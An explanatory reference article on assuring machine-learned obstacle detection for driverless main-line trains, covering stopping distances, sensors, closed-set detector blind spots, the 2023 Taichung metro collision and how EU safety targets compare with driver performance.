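# Machine-learned perception on the railway: assuring it against unfamiliar scenes

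## What must a driverless train see, and why is open track harder than a metro?

Machine-learned perception on the railway uses cameras and other sensors, with software trained on recorded examples, to find people and objects on or near the track. Its hardest application is the driverless train. Driverless metros have run since the 1980s and generally don't need such software, because the public cannot reach their tracks. Main lines have level crossings, open platforms and long unfenced stretches, and part of the driver's job is to watch for anything that has got onto the line.

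### Driving, protecting and watching

Railways describe automation on a scale of four Grades of Automation (GoA). The table follows *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023), which sets out what EUG, an association of European railways, wants from automatic driving. The last column shows what each grade implies for watching the track.

| Grade | Staff on the train | Driving | Checking that the track is clear |
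|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA2 | Driver | Equipment, once the driver starts it | Driver |
| GoA3 | Attendant, no driver | Equipment; the attendant can take over in an emergency | Equipment, unless the track is closed |
| GoA4 | Nobody able to operate the train | Equipment | Equipment, unless the track is closed |

The important step here is from GoA2 to GoA3. A GoA2 train already accelerates, coasts and stops by itself, but someone in the cab still watches the track ahead.

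Two systems share the rest of the work. Automatic Train Operation (ATO) controls traction and brakes, keeps to the timetable and stops the train at the right spot on the platform. The European Train Control System (ETCS) limits how far and how fast the train can run. Its trackside equipment locates each train and sends it a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated point. The onboard computer uses that authority and the train's braking performance to continuously calculate the highest safe speed, and applies the brakes if the train exceeds it. Because ETCS intervenes if ATO drives too fast, EUG classes ATO as "not a safety critical system".

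ETCS can keep trains apart because trains report their positions by radio and their wheels register on axle counters or on electrical circuits in the rails. These systems don't detect a hiker, and they usually don't detect a fallen tree or a car stalled on a crossing. A train therefore gets the same movement authority whether the next kilometre of track is empty or has a person on it. European law has so far left the driver to watch for such obstacles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/693* (2026), which replaced the technical annexes of the EU's signalling rules in May 2026, specifies ATO only up to GoA2.

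The accident figures fit this division of labour. According to Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU* (2025), 750 people died in railway accidents in the EU in 2024. Of these, 65.6% were unauthorised people on the tracks, and another 25.5% died in level-crossing accidents. Collisions in the narrower statistical sense, which excludes both groups, made up only about 0.6% of European railway accidents in 2019, according to *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles* (Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues, 2022).

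### Closed metros and open lines

Automatic metros opened in Kobe and Lille in the 1980s, according to *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues of the French rail safety authority EPSF. Main lines are harder to automate, largely because they lack the civil engineering that protects a metro's track. Railway engineers sometimes call an automatic metro a "horizontal lift", a phrase that *OSDaR23* (Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues, 2023) applies to systems like the Nuremberg U-Bahn, where trains run in tunnels and other enclosed spaces. Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* that restricted access and platform doors let the designers assume the track is clear. The trains therefore do not need to detect obstacles.

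Rosić and colleagues report that most EU infrastructure managers do not consider it feasible to fence the main lines too, because of the cost, and that in practice fences do not keep everything off the track. Level crossings would also remain.

Rosić and colleagues asked 68 train drivers in Serbia, who had worked for almost 22 years on average, about encounters on the line. Fifty-one had struck a person, suicides included, 49 had been in a collision at a level crossing, and 66 had narrowly avoided hitting a person. The sample is small and the drivers gave many of the numbers from memory, so rates calculated from it would be unreliable. But the survey does show that encounters with people are an ordinary part of the job, and that accident statistics understate them by leaving out near misses.

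A train may meet many kinds of object, some of them strange. Tagiew and colleagues list pedestrians, road vehicles, animals, trees, rocks, fires and even bicycles hanging from the overhead wire, along with railway items such as buffer stops and misplaced drag shoes (metal wedges that staff lay on a rail to hold wagons). Bätz and colleagues add vegetation growing into the train's path, the behaviour of passengers, and signals. The equipment must also judge where an object is in relation to the train's path, because a person standing on a platform is normally just a passenger, but a person on the track a few metres away is an emergency. It therefore has to trace the train's route through the switches ahead, work out the space the train will sweep through, estimate how far away the object is, and predict whether it will enter that space. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather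 Conditions* (2026), a survey of fixed sensors, notes that national authorities may set different minimum sizes for what counts as an obstacle.

### How far ahead a train must look

A car driver can swerve. A train can whistle or brake, and steel wheels on steel rails grip poorly. The stopping distance is the distance covered before the brakes act plus the distance covered while they act:

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

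Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. The table assumes level track, a reaction time of 2 seconds and steady braking at 0.7 m/s². The last column gives the size, in the camera image, of a person standing at the full stopping distance. This size assumes a person 0.4 m wide and 1.7 m tall, an image 4,112 pixels across (the resolution of the best cameras in OSDaR23) and a lens that covers 30 degrees.

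| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total | Person in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 22 m | 88 m | 110 m | 28 × 118 pixels |
| 100 km/h | 56 m | 551 m | 607 m | 5 × 22 pixels |
| 160 km/h | 89 m | 1,411 m | 1,500 m | 2 × 9 pixels |

Stopping distance includes a term that grows with the square of speed, so a train going four times as fast needs nearly fourteen times the distance. At the stopping distance for 160 km/h, the person occupies about 18 of the image's roughly ten million pixels. A longer lens with a 10-degree field of view enlarges the person to about 6 × 27 pixels. But the image then covers a width of only about 260 m at that range, and on a curve the track soon leaves the frame, so Tagiew and colleagues call for several cameras set at different angles.

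Stopping distance depends heavily on the assumed deceleration. On slippery rail that allows only 0.5 m/s², the train needs more than 2,000 m to stop from 160 km/h; at 1 m/s² it needs less than 1,100 m. Different assumptions probably explain much of the spread in published figures. *LiDAR-Guided Monocular 3D Object Detection for Long-Range Railway Monitoring* (2025) cites braking distances of up to 1,000 m, against about 70 m for a car, while Hajj Assaf, von Einem and colleagues design for a target range of 1,500 m in *High-Precision Low-Cost Gimballing Platform for Long-Range Railway Obstacle Detection* (2022).

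Human drivers do not come close to this. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) collects field measurements of the distance at which drivers notice things. In German experiments, the median distance for noticing a person was 240 m, or 400 m if the person wore a safety jacket. At night it was under 60 m either way. Under the assumptions above, 240 m is enough to stop from about 60 km/h. On a fast line, the driver trusts that the track is clear and can often do little if it is not. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis of accident data from one European region, which estimated that drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility and about 12% across all conditions. Requiring a system to stop short of every person would therefore hold it to a much stricter standard than the driver it replaces. Which standard to apply depends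 on the safety targets.

Late detection still helps, though less than one might think. Suppose a train travelling at 160 km/h detects a person 500 m ahead. It starts to brake after 2 seconds and reaches the person at about 135 km/h, less than a second later than if it had not braked. The whistle probably does more good than the brakes, because it gives the person about ten seconds to get clear.

### What each sensor adds

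No commonly used sensor covers 1,500 m by itself. Colour cameras come nearest, since they record the finest detail and let software trace an object's outline and identify it. In *A Review of Vision-Based On-Board Obstacle Detection and Distance Estimation in Railways* (2021), Ristić-Durrant, Franke and Michels class ordinary cameras as unusable in tunnels and at night. A single camera also gives no direct measure of distance. Software can work out distance by comparing the views from two cameras side by side, but Hajj Assaf and colleagues put the useful range of simple pairs at roughly 80 m. For a much longer range, the cameras would have to be farther apart than the train is wide.

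Thermal infrared cameras detect body heat, so they can find people and animals in the dark. They miss objects at the same temperature as their surroundings, such as a fallen tree, and their images have less contrast on hot days. Their resolution is also low. The infrared cameras in OSDaR23 produce images of 640 × 480 pixels, and with the same 30-degree lens, a person at 1,500 m would fill less than half a pixel.

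Lidar sends out laser pulses and times the echoes to produce a cloud of points with exact distances, but its range is limited. Hajj Assaf and colleagues give less than 300 m as typical for sensors that produce a dense cloud, and *LiDAR-Guided Monocular 3D Object Detection for Long-Range Railway Monitoring* gives 250 to 500 m. By the formula above, a train can stop within 300 m from just under 70 km/h, and within 500 m from about 90 km/h. Radar does the same with radio waves and can reach beyond 1,000 m, but at such distances it needs a large target that reflects well, usually a metal one. It might detect a lorry on a crossing, but probably not a pedestrian.

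Sources differ on how well lidar works in bad weather. *SynRailObs* (2025) groups it with radar as relatively stable in varied conditions, whereas Ristić-Durrant and colleagues list heavy rain among its limits. When designing a train, it is safer to assume that heavy rain limits lidar.

Designers address these gaps by combining sensors. The vehicle that recorded OSDaR23 carried six colour cameras, three infrared cameras, six lidars and a radar. Hajj Assaf and colleagues propose a more unusual combination, in which a camera picks out an object and a motorised mount points a laser at it. The laser has a range of kilometres but a very narrow beam, so the mount must aim to within about 7.6 thousandths of a degree to hit a person at 1,500 m. Their prototype achieved 6.2 thousandths in an indoor test. However, the laser can only measure the distance to something the camera has already flagged,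 and that object may cover very few pixels in the camera's image.

### How a learned detector works

Engineers used to hand-code the rules for interpreting an image. Many of the older railway methods that Ristić-Durrant and colleagues review look for edges, follow the two rails into the distance and treat the first break in them as the end of the clear track. A learned detector gets its rules from examples. People first mark every object of interest in thousands of images with a box and a label. A neural network, a long chain of calculations with adjustable numbers called parameters, then predicts boxes and labels for each image. The training program compares these with the human ones and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference, repeating this over the whole collection many times.

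The finished detector takes in an image and returns a list of detections, each with a box, a class label and a confidence score. RAIL-BENCH, the benchmark by Bätz and colleagues, uses seven classes: train, signal, signal pole, catenary pole, road vehicle, bicycle and person. It divides 2,500 images into 1,500 for training, 500 for validation (comparing versions during development) and 500 for the final test. The images are split by location so that no detector can score well by memorising a place, and the organisers withhold the correct answers for the test images.

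The seven classes do not include trees or rocks. A detector trained on that list alone is a closed-set detector, which means it can report only the kinds of object it was trained on.

Someone must also set the confidence score at which the train reacts. A lower threshold detects more real people but also mistakes more shadows for people. At ten images a second, one camera produces 36,000 images an hour, so one false alarm in every 10,000 images would trigger the brakes three or four times an hour. Checking that an object persists over several images removes some of these alarms but makes the train react slightly later.

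How serious a perception mistake is depends on how the train responds to it. Boucault and colleagues imagine a detector that can report no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock or smoke. The train makes an emergency stop for a human, animal, tree or rock, but speeds up to the permitted maximum for smoke. Mistaking a person for a deer is harmless because the train brakes either way, while mistaking a person for smoke is about the worst error the system could make. Both errors would count equally in a simple tally of wrong labels.

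### Stated conditions, and two ways to fail

Nobody can test a detector for every railway in every weather, so developers define an operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the lines, speeds, light, weather and surroundings in which the system is meant to work. Boucault and colleagues call a similar concept an "area of use", and would require the safety demonstration to guarantee that the train never operates outside it. As the stopping-distance table shows, a narrow ODD can make detection much easier. At 40 km/h in daylight, 110 m of reliable detection is enough, and a person at that distance fills more than 3,000 pixels. But an ODD can only restrict conditions that somebody can check, such as speed or visibility, so a fallen scaffold or a person in a carnival costume may still appear on the track on a clear day, at low speed, on an approved line.

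Such a case is one of two different dangers. In the first, a component breaks, as when a cable fails, a lens cracks or a memory chip corrupts a number. In the second, every component works as intended but the detector still misjudges the scene. Boucault and colleagues draw a similar line between calculation errors, which faulty hardware or programming tools can cause in any software, and errors specific to machine learning. They attribute the latter to a type of model that cannot represent the true boundary between classes, training data that do not represent the area of use, or a training run that settles on poor parameter values.

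Railway safety engineers have long experience with breakdowns. They usually grade a safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4 and sets how rigorously they must develop the function and how rarely it may fail dangerously. ETCS is an example from the top of the scale. For the hazard that a train exceeds its speed or distance limits, the Commission's regulation sets a tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for random failures of the onboard equipment, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous running. Engineers can support such a figure with known failure rates for components and with duplicate computers that check each other. Rosić and colleagues want obstacle-detection hardware to reach at least the same SIL as the other signalling equipment on the train. They separately require the system to deal with obstacles at least as safely as a train driver does.

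Breakdown and misjudgement should be treated separately, because the remedies for breakdown do little against misjudgement. Two identical computers running the same network on the same image will produce the same output, even if the network mistakes a grey coat against grey ballast for background. Inspecting the program is not enough either. Boucault and colleagues point out that with conventional software, an assessor can verify that the rules are complete and correctly coded, and correct results follow. A learned detector can be coded flawlessly and still give the wrong answer, because its results also depend on parameter values derived from the training data. The detector also can't be proved correct against a written definition, because nobody has one that covers how every person on every track will look in an image. Boucault and colleagues therefore expect the safety demonstration to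 rest partly on statistics.

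## Which unfamiliar scenes does a railway present, and why do learned detectors miss them?

Statistical test results for a detector apply only to scenes like those tested. The railway also produces out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the training data in ways that may make the detector's output unreliable. The table groups these inputs by what has changed, because a remedy for one kind may not work for another.

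| Kind of scene | Railway examples | What differs from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Object of no trained class | A rock, a pallet, part of a fallen crane | The object |
| Known object in a strange pose or place | A person lying between the rails, a bicycle across them | Its outline or position |
| Degraded sensing | Rain on the lens, glare, snow, a tunnel exit | The image of everything |
| Changed surroundings | Engineering works, new rolling stock, overgrown track | The background |
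| Slow change | Years of new clothing, new vehicles and ageing lenses | A little of everything |

The kinds overlap. A track worker crouching beside new scaffolding in heavy rain belongs to three of them.

### What trains run into

Accident statistics are much more informative about ordinary cases than unusual ones. About nine in ten railway deaths in Eurostat's figures involve unauthorised people or level crossings, so a detector trained to recognise only people and road vehicles would at least have a class for what the train hit in most fatal accidents.

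For the rest, the EU's common safety indicators are too coarse. Away from level crossings, they group almost everything a train can hit except other trains, from a fallen tree to a lost load, under one heading, obstacles within the clearance gauge (the space that must stay free for trains). They also count only significant accidents, meaning those that kill or seriously injure someone, do at least €150,000 of damage or stop traffic for hours, so they leave out a collision in which a train knocks a pallet aside and carries on.

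Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *RailVQA*, a set of test questions about views from the cab, that rare anomalies often cause serious incidents. They give no count, and the European deaths mostly involve people and vehicles. The claim is more plausible for accidents that kill people on board. In April 2021 a Taroko Express in Taiwan hit a crane truck that had slid onto the line from a service road. The derailment killed 49 people and injured 213 (Taipei Times, 2022).

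Recognising the truck would not have been enough to prevent that collision. The driver had about seven seconds and had slowed only to 123 km/h at impact, according to the broadcaster FTV News. At that speed a train covers about 240 m in seven seconds, while the braking assumptions used earlier in this reference give a stopping distance of about 900 m.

Other collisions show how varied the objects are:

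- Near Voorschoten in the Netherlands, a freight train and then an intercity train hit a works crane that was crossing the tracks after maintenance in April 2023, according to the Municipality of Voorschoten's *Dutch Safety Board Publishes Final Report on the Voorschoten Train Accident*.
- In Washington, equipment and structures at one metro station caused three collisions because they intruded into the space that a moving train fills, according to WMSC's *W0397 W0398 Collisions at or Near Minnesota Ave Station* (2025), a review by the metro's safety commission.
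- On Taipei's driverless Wenhu line, a train ran over something in 2016 that Taipei Times (2016) could describe only as an unidentified obstacle.
- On Taiwan's east coast, part of a frame above the track collapsed in November 2024 and struck the side of a passing train, as Taiwan News reported. No forward-looking sensor would have helped, because the steel fell while the train was already there.

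These are individual cases, so they can't establish rates. Still, in all but the Wenhu case the object came from construction work or from the railway itself, and such objects are scarce in training data. *CogRail* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 datasets for detecting intrusions on the track. The targets listed for eleven of them include pedestrians, and those for one include stones. No list mentions a crane or a fallen railway structure, though several end in "etc."

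### An object with no class

A detector with RAIL-BENCH's seven classes might have a training image that shows a rock beside the rails. The annotators would draw boxes around the people, signals and poles, but not the rock, because no class fits it.

During training, a typical network examines thousands of regions of the image and gives each one a score between 0 and 1 for every class. Around a labelled person, the target score is 1 for "person" and 0 for the other six classes. Around the rock, the target is 0 for all seven, just as it is for a patch of gravel or sky. A common penalty for a score p whose target is 0 is:

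penalty = −ln(1 − p)

The penalty is 2.3 if the network scores the rock 0.9 as a road vehicle, but only 0.01 if it scores the rock 0.01. Training reduces this penalty by pushing the rock's scores towards zero. After enough such images, the network scores rocks much like ballast.

Benchmarks reward the same behaviour. RAIL-BENCH ranks detectors by average precision (AP), which accounts for both missed objects and false detections, so a detector can lower its score by drawing a box around the rock but not by ignoring it. Bätz and colleagues also let annotators mark an object "ignore" if they are unsure of its category. Under the usual scoring rules, such an object counts neither for nor against the detector. These rules are reasonable for comparing detectors on seven classes, but a good score is very little evidence of how a detector handles objects outside those classes.

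Lowering the confidence threshold does not help much, because training has pushed the rock's scores into the same range as the gravel's. If the threshold is low enough for the detector to report the rock, the detector will probably report a lot of gravel too.

A crane boom lying on the track raises a slightly different problem, because probably no training image shows one. Training therefore never directly set the detector's scores for a boom, and they depend on what the boom happens to resemble. If it resembles none of the classes the detector was trained on, the detector returns an empty list of detections, as it would for an empty track.

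A detector might also give an object the wrong label with high confidence. Crane booms are steel lattices, as are many of the catenary poles that hold up overhead wires. RAIL-BENCH has about 26,000 labelled catenary poles, more than any other class of object in its detection task. A detector might well report a fallen boom as one of these. Trains routinely pass such poles without braking, so this label would give no reason to brake unless another part of the system detected that the object was lying across the rails.

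High confidence would not expose the mistake. Many detectors compute one raw score z for each class and one for background, then convert them into confidences that add up to 1:

confidence in class i = e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^z over all classes and background)

Suppose the boom's raw scores are 5 for catenary pole, 2 for background and 0 for each of the other six classes. The confidence in "catenary pole" is then 148 / (148 + 7 + 6), or 92%. An object that matches every class poorly might score 10 lower on each, but the confidence would still be 92%, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. The confidence shows which of the listed classes fits best, and the list has no class for "none of these". The background class does not serve that purpose, because training uses it for everything that the train can safely ignore.

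Other detectors, including recent versions of the widely used YOLO family, score each class separately, so all the scores can be low at once. These detectors don't have to choose a class, but when every score is low, they again report nothing.

Adding classes to a detector should help it with the objects concerned, but somebody has to think of each object first. Tian and colleagues cut more than 2,000 objects, including cows, sheep and stones, out of other photographs and pasted them into railway scenes, because the original railway images contained few such objects. Zhang and colleagues added labels for common obstacles such as pedestrians and vehicles to their detector.

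General vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are not limited to a short list of classes. Zhang and colleagues combine one with their small detector, but they warn that such models need a lot of computation to run on continuous video and can describe things that are not there. A later section discusses whether a system can flag an unfamiliar scene without naming the object.

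### Familiar objects in unfamiliar scenes

A detector may miss a person lying between the rails even though "person" is one of its classes, because it learned the class from examples, and most people in railway images are probably standing or walking. A person lying lengthwise between the rails is also a much smaller target, measuring perhaps 0.5 m by 0.25 m when seen from the feet or head. At 110 m, that is about 35 × 17 pixels with the camera described earlier, less than a fifth of the area that a standing person covers.

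More data can help directly here, since each labelled picture of a person lying down raises the "person" score. According to Bätz and colleagues, the public dataset RailGoerl24 contains staged dangerous scenes with people and bicycles, but all of its recordings come from one location. A detector trained on it might recognise the pose at that location but miss it on another line.

A correct label doesn't show where an object is. A bicycle leaning against a platform fence and one lying across the rails can get the same label and the same confidence. Tian and colleagues separately test whether an object is outside the railway, on the ballast or on the track.

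When sensing is degraded, a detector may miss even an ordinary object because the camera has lost the information needed to find it. A raindrop on the lens blurs the same part of every image, so checking several images in a row does not help. Snow can hide the rails that the software uses to work out the train's path. Inside a tunnel, a camera set for the dark may show the exit as a white patch. On a fast line, that patch may hide much of the track within stopping distance for most of the approach.

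Darkness can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy. *臺中捷運股份有限公司赴印尼參加東亞運輸學會第十六屆國際學術論文研討會(EASTS 2025)出國報告* (洪 and 姚, 2025), a conference report by two employees of Taichung's metro, relays a survey of road-traffic cameras that puts the accuracy of the detector YOLOv8 at 60–80% by day and 15–25% at night. The exact figures are a poor guide to performance on a train, because the road cameras are fixed and film headlights, but a drop of that size would matter on any railway. The ODD can at least exclude darkness.

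Changed surroundings can cause both false alarms and missed detections. Tian and colleagues note that older methods, which compare each image with a stored background, often give false alarms when the light or vegetation changes. A learned detector's parameters also reflect the backgrounds it was trained on, although it stores no background image. Orange netting at a works site may be falsely detected as people, and a worker in orange may be hard to distinguish from the netting. If false alarms become a nuisance, the operator will be tempted to raise the detection threshold and accept more misses.

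A detector can learn from its labels to miss vegetation on the track. Bätz and colleagues report that RailSem19, a collection of 8,500 images published in 2019, does not label plants growing on the track as vegetation, because its annotation rules favour the track classes there. A network trained on those labels learns to classify overgrown track as track. A slight intrusion by a structure, as in Washington, can instead be too small for the camera to resolve. At 600 m, one pixel of the camera described earlier spans about 8 cm, so a beam that sticks out 5 cm too far is not visible as an intrusion.

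Slow change is the hardest to notice because no single day looks unusual. Trains often stay in service for 30 years or more, and over that time lenses scratch, trees grow, and new things appear in the street and then on the track. A detector can therefore become less reliable than it was when the railway approved it, even if its parameters stay the same. Electric scooters, for example, were rare before about 2018, so a detector trained on older pictures may have no example of one lying across a crossing. The 2026 benchmarks by Tian and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues both still draw on RailSem19.

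### The Taichung collision

On 10 May 2023, a driverless metro train in Taichung, Taiwan, hit a crane boom that had fallen from a building site. One passenger died and 15 people were injured. The most detailed account is the *調查報告* (investigation report) by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog. It draws on the findings of the Taiwan Transportation Safety Board.

The line runs at GoA4 on its own right of way, almost all of it elevated. An attendant was on board to help passengers, not to drive. The boom came to rest about 150 m beyond Feng-le Park station while the train was stopping there, according to Taipei Times (2023).

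| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:27:03 | The boom lands on the line; the train stops at the platform |
| 12:27:04 | Power alarms begin in the control room |
| 12:27:13 | A guard on the platform turns towards the noise |
| 12:27:26 | The doors close; the attendant and passengers notice dust ahead |
| 12:27:29 | The train departs |
| 12:27:31 | The guard raises a hand to stop it; the attendant does not understand the signal |
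| 12:27:34 | The attendant calls the control room and reaches for the key to the emergency brake |
| 12:27:40 | The control room answers |
| 12:27:46 | The train hits the boom at 43.7 km/h |

The train had no learned perception, and the line had no system to warn of intrusions. The train's only obstacle sensor was a bar under the front that triggers the emergency brake when it strikes something. It worked as designed and, according to the log, triggered at the collision.

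The control room received warnings about the power supply on the opposite track, which the boom had cut and which came back automatically within seconds. The train's own track showed no power fault until the impact. Staff treated the alarms as an electrical problem and asked stations to check for people stuck in lifts. Three of the six people on duty were at lunch, and the controller covering the main line had the display set to other parts of the network. The Control Yuan's formal reprimand, *糾正案文*, also blames small text, missing alarm sounds and vague descriptions for the lost chance to respond.

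The designers had assumed that the track would be clear. According to Taipei Times (2023), the operator's president told the city council that the company's risk assessments had not covered an object "falling from the sky". A team that leaves such an object out of its risk assessment is unlikely to include it among a detector's classes.

There was enough time for learned perception to prevent the collision. The train stood at the platform for 26 seconds after the boom landed, so a system that recognised a blocked track could have kept it there. Even after departure, a rough calculation suggests that braking at 1 m/s² from 12:27:40, the second in which the control room answered the attendant, would have stopped the train short of the boom.

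It was midday, and the boom was large enough to see. At 150 m, each metre of it would have covered about 50 pixels in the camera described earlier. But the attendant saw the boom only as the dust hiding it thinned, and a camera would probably have had the same difficulty. Once the view cleared, a closed-set detector might still have reported the boom as a catenary pole or missed it.

The dust could even have made things worse. In the example by Boucault and colleagues described earlier, the train speeds up if its detector reports smoke. Station staff at Taichung mistook the dust for smoke. A detector could easily have made the same mistake, and under that rule the train would then have accelerated towards the boom.

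A system that checks for any solid object in the train's path, without having to identify it, would have had a better chance. So would a much simpler device, an emergency stop button on the platform. The guard knew something was wrong before the train left, but the platform had no such button, and the switches that cut the power were behind locked doors or covers. The Safety Board criticised the lack of a system to detect large objects in its interim bulletin, FTV News reported. In its final report, the Board recommended emergency stop buttons on the platforms, according to FTV News' *Transport board releases report on deadly Taichung MRT accident* (2024).

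The operator proposed the buttons and an "intelligent" device to recognise obstacles from farther away. It also left the cover over the emergency brake unlocked, so attendants can open it and press the button within three seconds. Work on the power alarms began in June 2025, according to the Control Yuan's *監察院糾正案件結案情形一覽表* (2026). In November 2025, 洪 and 姚 wrote that the company was still studying how to use image recognition in its operations.

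## How reliable must obstacle detection be?

No detector finds every obstacle, so someone must decide how many misses are acceptable. In the EU, that decision follows Regulation 402/2013, the common safety method for assessing risk. Whoever proposes a significant change to the railway must list the hazards and show that each remaining risk is acceptable. Driverless running on main lines is a significant change, according to *Risk Analysis for Automatic Train Operation* (Braband, Kinas and colleagues, 2023), a paper on the German research project ATO-RISK.

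### Three ways to accept a risk

The regulation offers three principles: following a code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, and estimating the risk explicitly. The proposer may pick a different one for each hazard.

Using a code of practice takes the least work. If the railway sector generally recognises a standard that deals with the hazard in question, complying with it is sufficient and nobody has to estimate the risk. Braband and colleagues find that an existing European standard is enough for fire on board, because it already covers automated trains without trained staff. They use German guidance for Nuremberg's driverless metro to address people on the track at a platform. This guidance leads to SIL 1 and takes a ball 30 cm across as the smallest object the system must detect. They apply it only to trains that are stopping, since metro trains do not pass platforms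 at main-line speeds.

Open track has no such code. No industry has universal rules for safety-critical machine learning, Thomas and Conrad write in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (2025). Existing codes usually assume a driver, according to *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025) from Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership.

Braband and colleagues nevertheless treat the German law that forbids the public to enter the railway as a code of practice covering trespassers and suicides. Designers should still make the system detect these people as well as they can, but need not calculate whether that is good enough. The calculation covers children, people with disabilities, people who have slipped down a bank, and track workers. In practice a camera can't tell a trespasser from a lost person with dementia, so a detector designed for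 one will also detect the other. But the exclusion can greatly change the result of the calculation, because unauthorised people account for about two-thirds of railway deaths in the EU, even with suicides left out of the figures.

A system can be assessed by comparison with a similar one only if that reference system has proved acceptably safe in use, has similar functions and interfaces, and works under similar operational and environmental conditions. Driverless metros fail the requirement for similar operational and environmental conditions because their tracks are closed. Europe's Rail studied the software that drives the train and responds to incidents, and left perception to a separate study. It could not settle any hazard through such a comparison.

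Tagiew and Balaji argue that the remaining candidate, the driver, can legally serve as the similar system, with colour cameras taking the place of eyes. Lidar has no human counterpart, so a designer who uses it needs a further argument for safety, which can make approval harder even when lidar improves the train's view.

Explicit risk estimation means working out how often a failure would cause harm and comparing the result with a target. The regulation's design targets are 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for a technical failure that could directly kill many people, and 10⁻⁷ for one that could kill at least one person in a very small group. Europe's Rail starts from these targets and relaxes them when something independent stands between the failure and the accident, such as ETCS, a member of staff or a physical precondition. For a missed obstacle, the precondition is that an obstacle is present,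 but it is hard to know how often that happens. Braband and colleagues judged that Germany lacks the data for a fully numerical analysis, and instead used a German standard that scores types of accident and safeguards.

### Five figures that do not match

By that method, the project derived requirements from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3, depending on the function. In the bands that Europe's Rail uses, SIL 1 means between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 3 between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. Braband and colleagues checked their results against other methods and aimed for agreement within an order of magnitude. That is a sensible aim with so little data, but each SIL also spans one order of magnitude, so results that agree this closely can still fall in different SILs.

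The German project safe.trAIn, which worked on a driverless regional train, chose a different kind of target, a 1% probability of failure on demand. Thomas and Conrad report that this figure rests on "additional considerations" extending the work of Braband and colleagues, but they do not give the calculation.

Thomas and Conrad also mention an assumed human error probability of 10⁻³ per hour. The unit is probably wrong. Braband and colleagues derive 10⁻³ per action for a driver dealing with an obstacle that is clearly recognisable as one. A method long used in Germany gives 2 × 10⁻³, which they halve to avoid requiring too little of a machine. A British railway method gives 3 to 9 × 10⁻³. A failure rate of 10⁻³ per hour would be at least a hundred times too high even for SIL 1. The same figure is demanding if it means the chance of error per obstacle, which fits Thomas and Conrad's remark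 that it leads to comparatively high safety objectives.

Human reliability also depends heavily on the task. *Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025) cites research showing that drivers pass about one in 43,000 signals at danger. The British method suggests that their error rate with obvious obstacles is more than a hundred times as high. When it is unclear whether an object is an obstacle, the same method gives error probabilities of up to 1.

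The last figure, quoted earlier, comes from accident records. *Analysing Railway Accidents* (Lahneche, Haag and colleagues, 2024) estimates that drivers avoid 12% of collisions overall and 28% in good visibility, often rounded to 30%, so they fail to avoid 72% even when they can see well.

### From encounters to hours

Some of these figures are per hour and others per encounter. A simple formula connects them:

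dangerous failures per hour = encounters per hour × probability of failure on demand

If a train meets one avoidable obstacle in 10,000 hours of running and the system misses 1% of such obstacles, the rate of dangerous failures is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per hour, at the strict end of the SIL 1 band. The table converts the other figures using the same encounter rate.

| Figure | Failures per encounter | Dangerous failures per hour |
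|---|---|---|
| EU design target, at least one death | 0.1% | 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 1 | 1–10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01–0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| safe.trAIn | 1% | 10⁻⁶ |
| Driver error, obvious obstacle | 0.1–0.9% | 1 to 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Driver, all collisions in good visibility | 72% | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |

Accuracy can be compared with the hazard rates for SILs only after this conversion. At the rate assumed here, a system that succeeded in 99% of encounters would fall within the SIL 1 band. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the 80–99% accuracy typical of AI models with the hazard rates without converting it, and concludes that the models fall short. Accuracy on single images also differs from the success rate per encounter, because an encounter lasts for many images and mistakes on successive images tend to occur together.

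A SIL also requires a rigorous development process, not just a matching number, so the conversion shows only how strict each target is. Most of the figures lie within a factor of a hundred of one another, about what one would expect from such rough methods. The exception is the last row, which describes a driver who fails at least 80 times as often as the one in the row above.

### What the 28% measures

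Railways record collisions but seldom record the obstacles that trains stopped for in time. Lahneche and colleagues therefore had to infer how many obstacles there were. They assumed that a driver at night or on a curve never sees an obstacle soon enough to stop, so every obstacle in those conditions leads to a recorded accident. They also assumed that obstacles are equally common in all conditions. Under these assumptions, any shortfall in accidents on straight track in daylight is due to drivers seeing obstacles and stopping in time.

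Their records covered 921 accidents in one European region from January 2022 to January 2024, of which 611 had a usable location.

| Condition | Share of running | Share of accidents | Accidents relative to running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night, curve | 12.4% | 15.6% | 1.25 |
| Night, straight | 19.2% | 22.1% | 1.15 |
| Day, curve | 26.8% | 28.6% | 1.07 |
| Day, straight | 41.6% | 33.7% | 0.81 |

The three poor conditions together have a ratio of 1.13, so the share avoided in good visibility is 1 − 0.81/1.13, or 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Multiplying this 28% by the 41.6% of running that takes place in good visibility gives the overall 12%.

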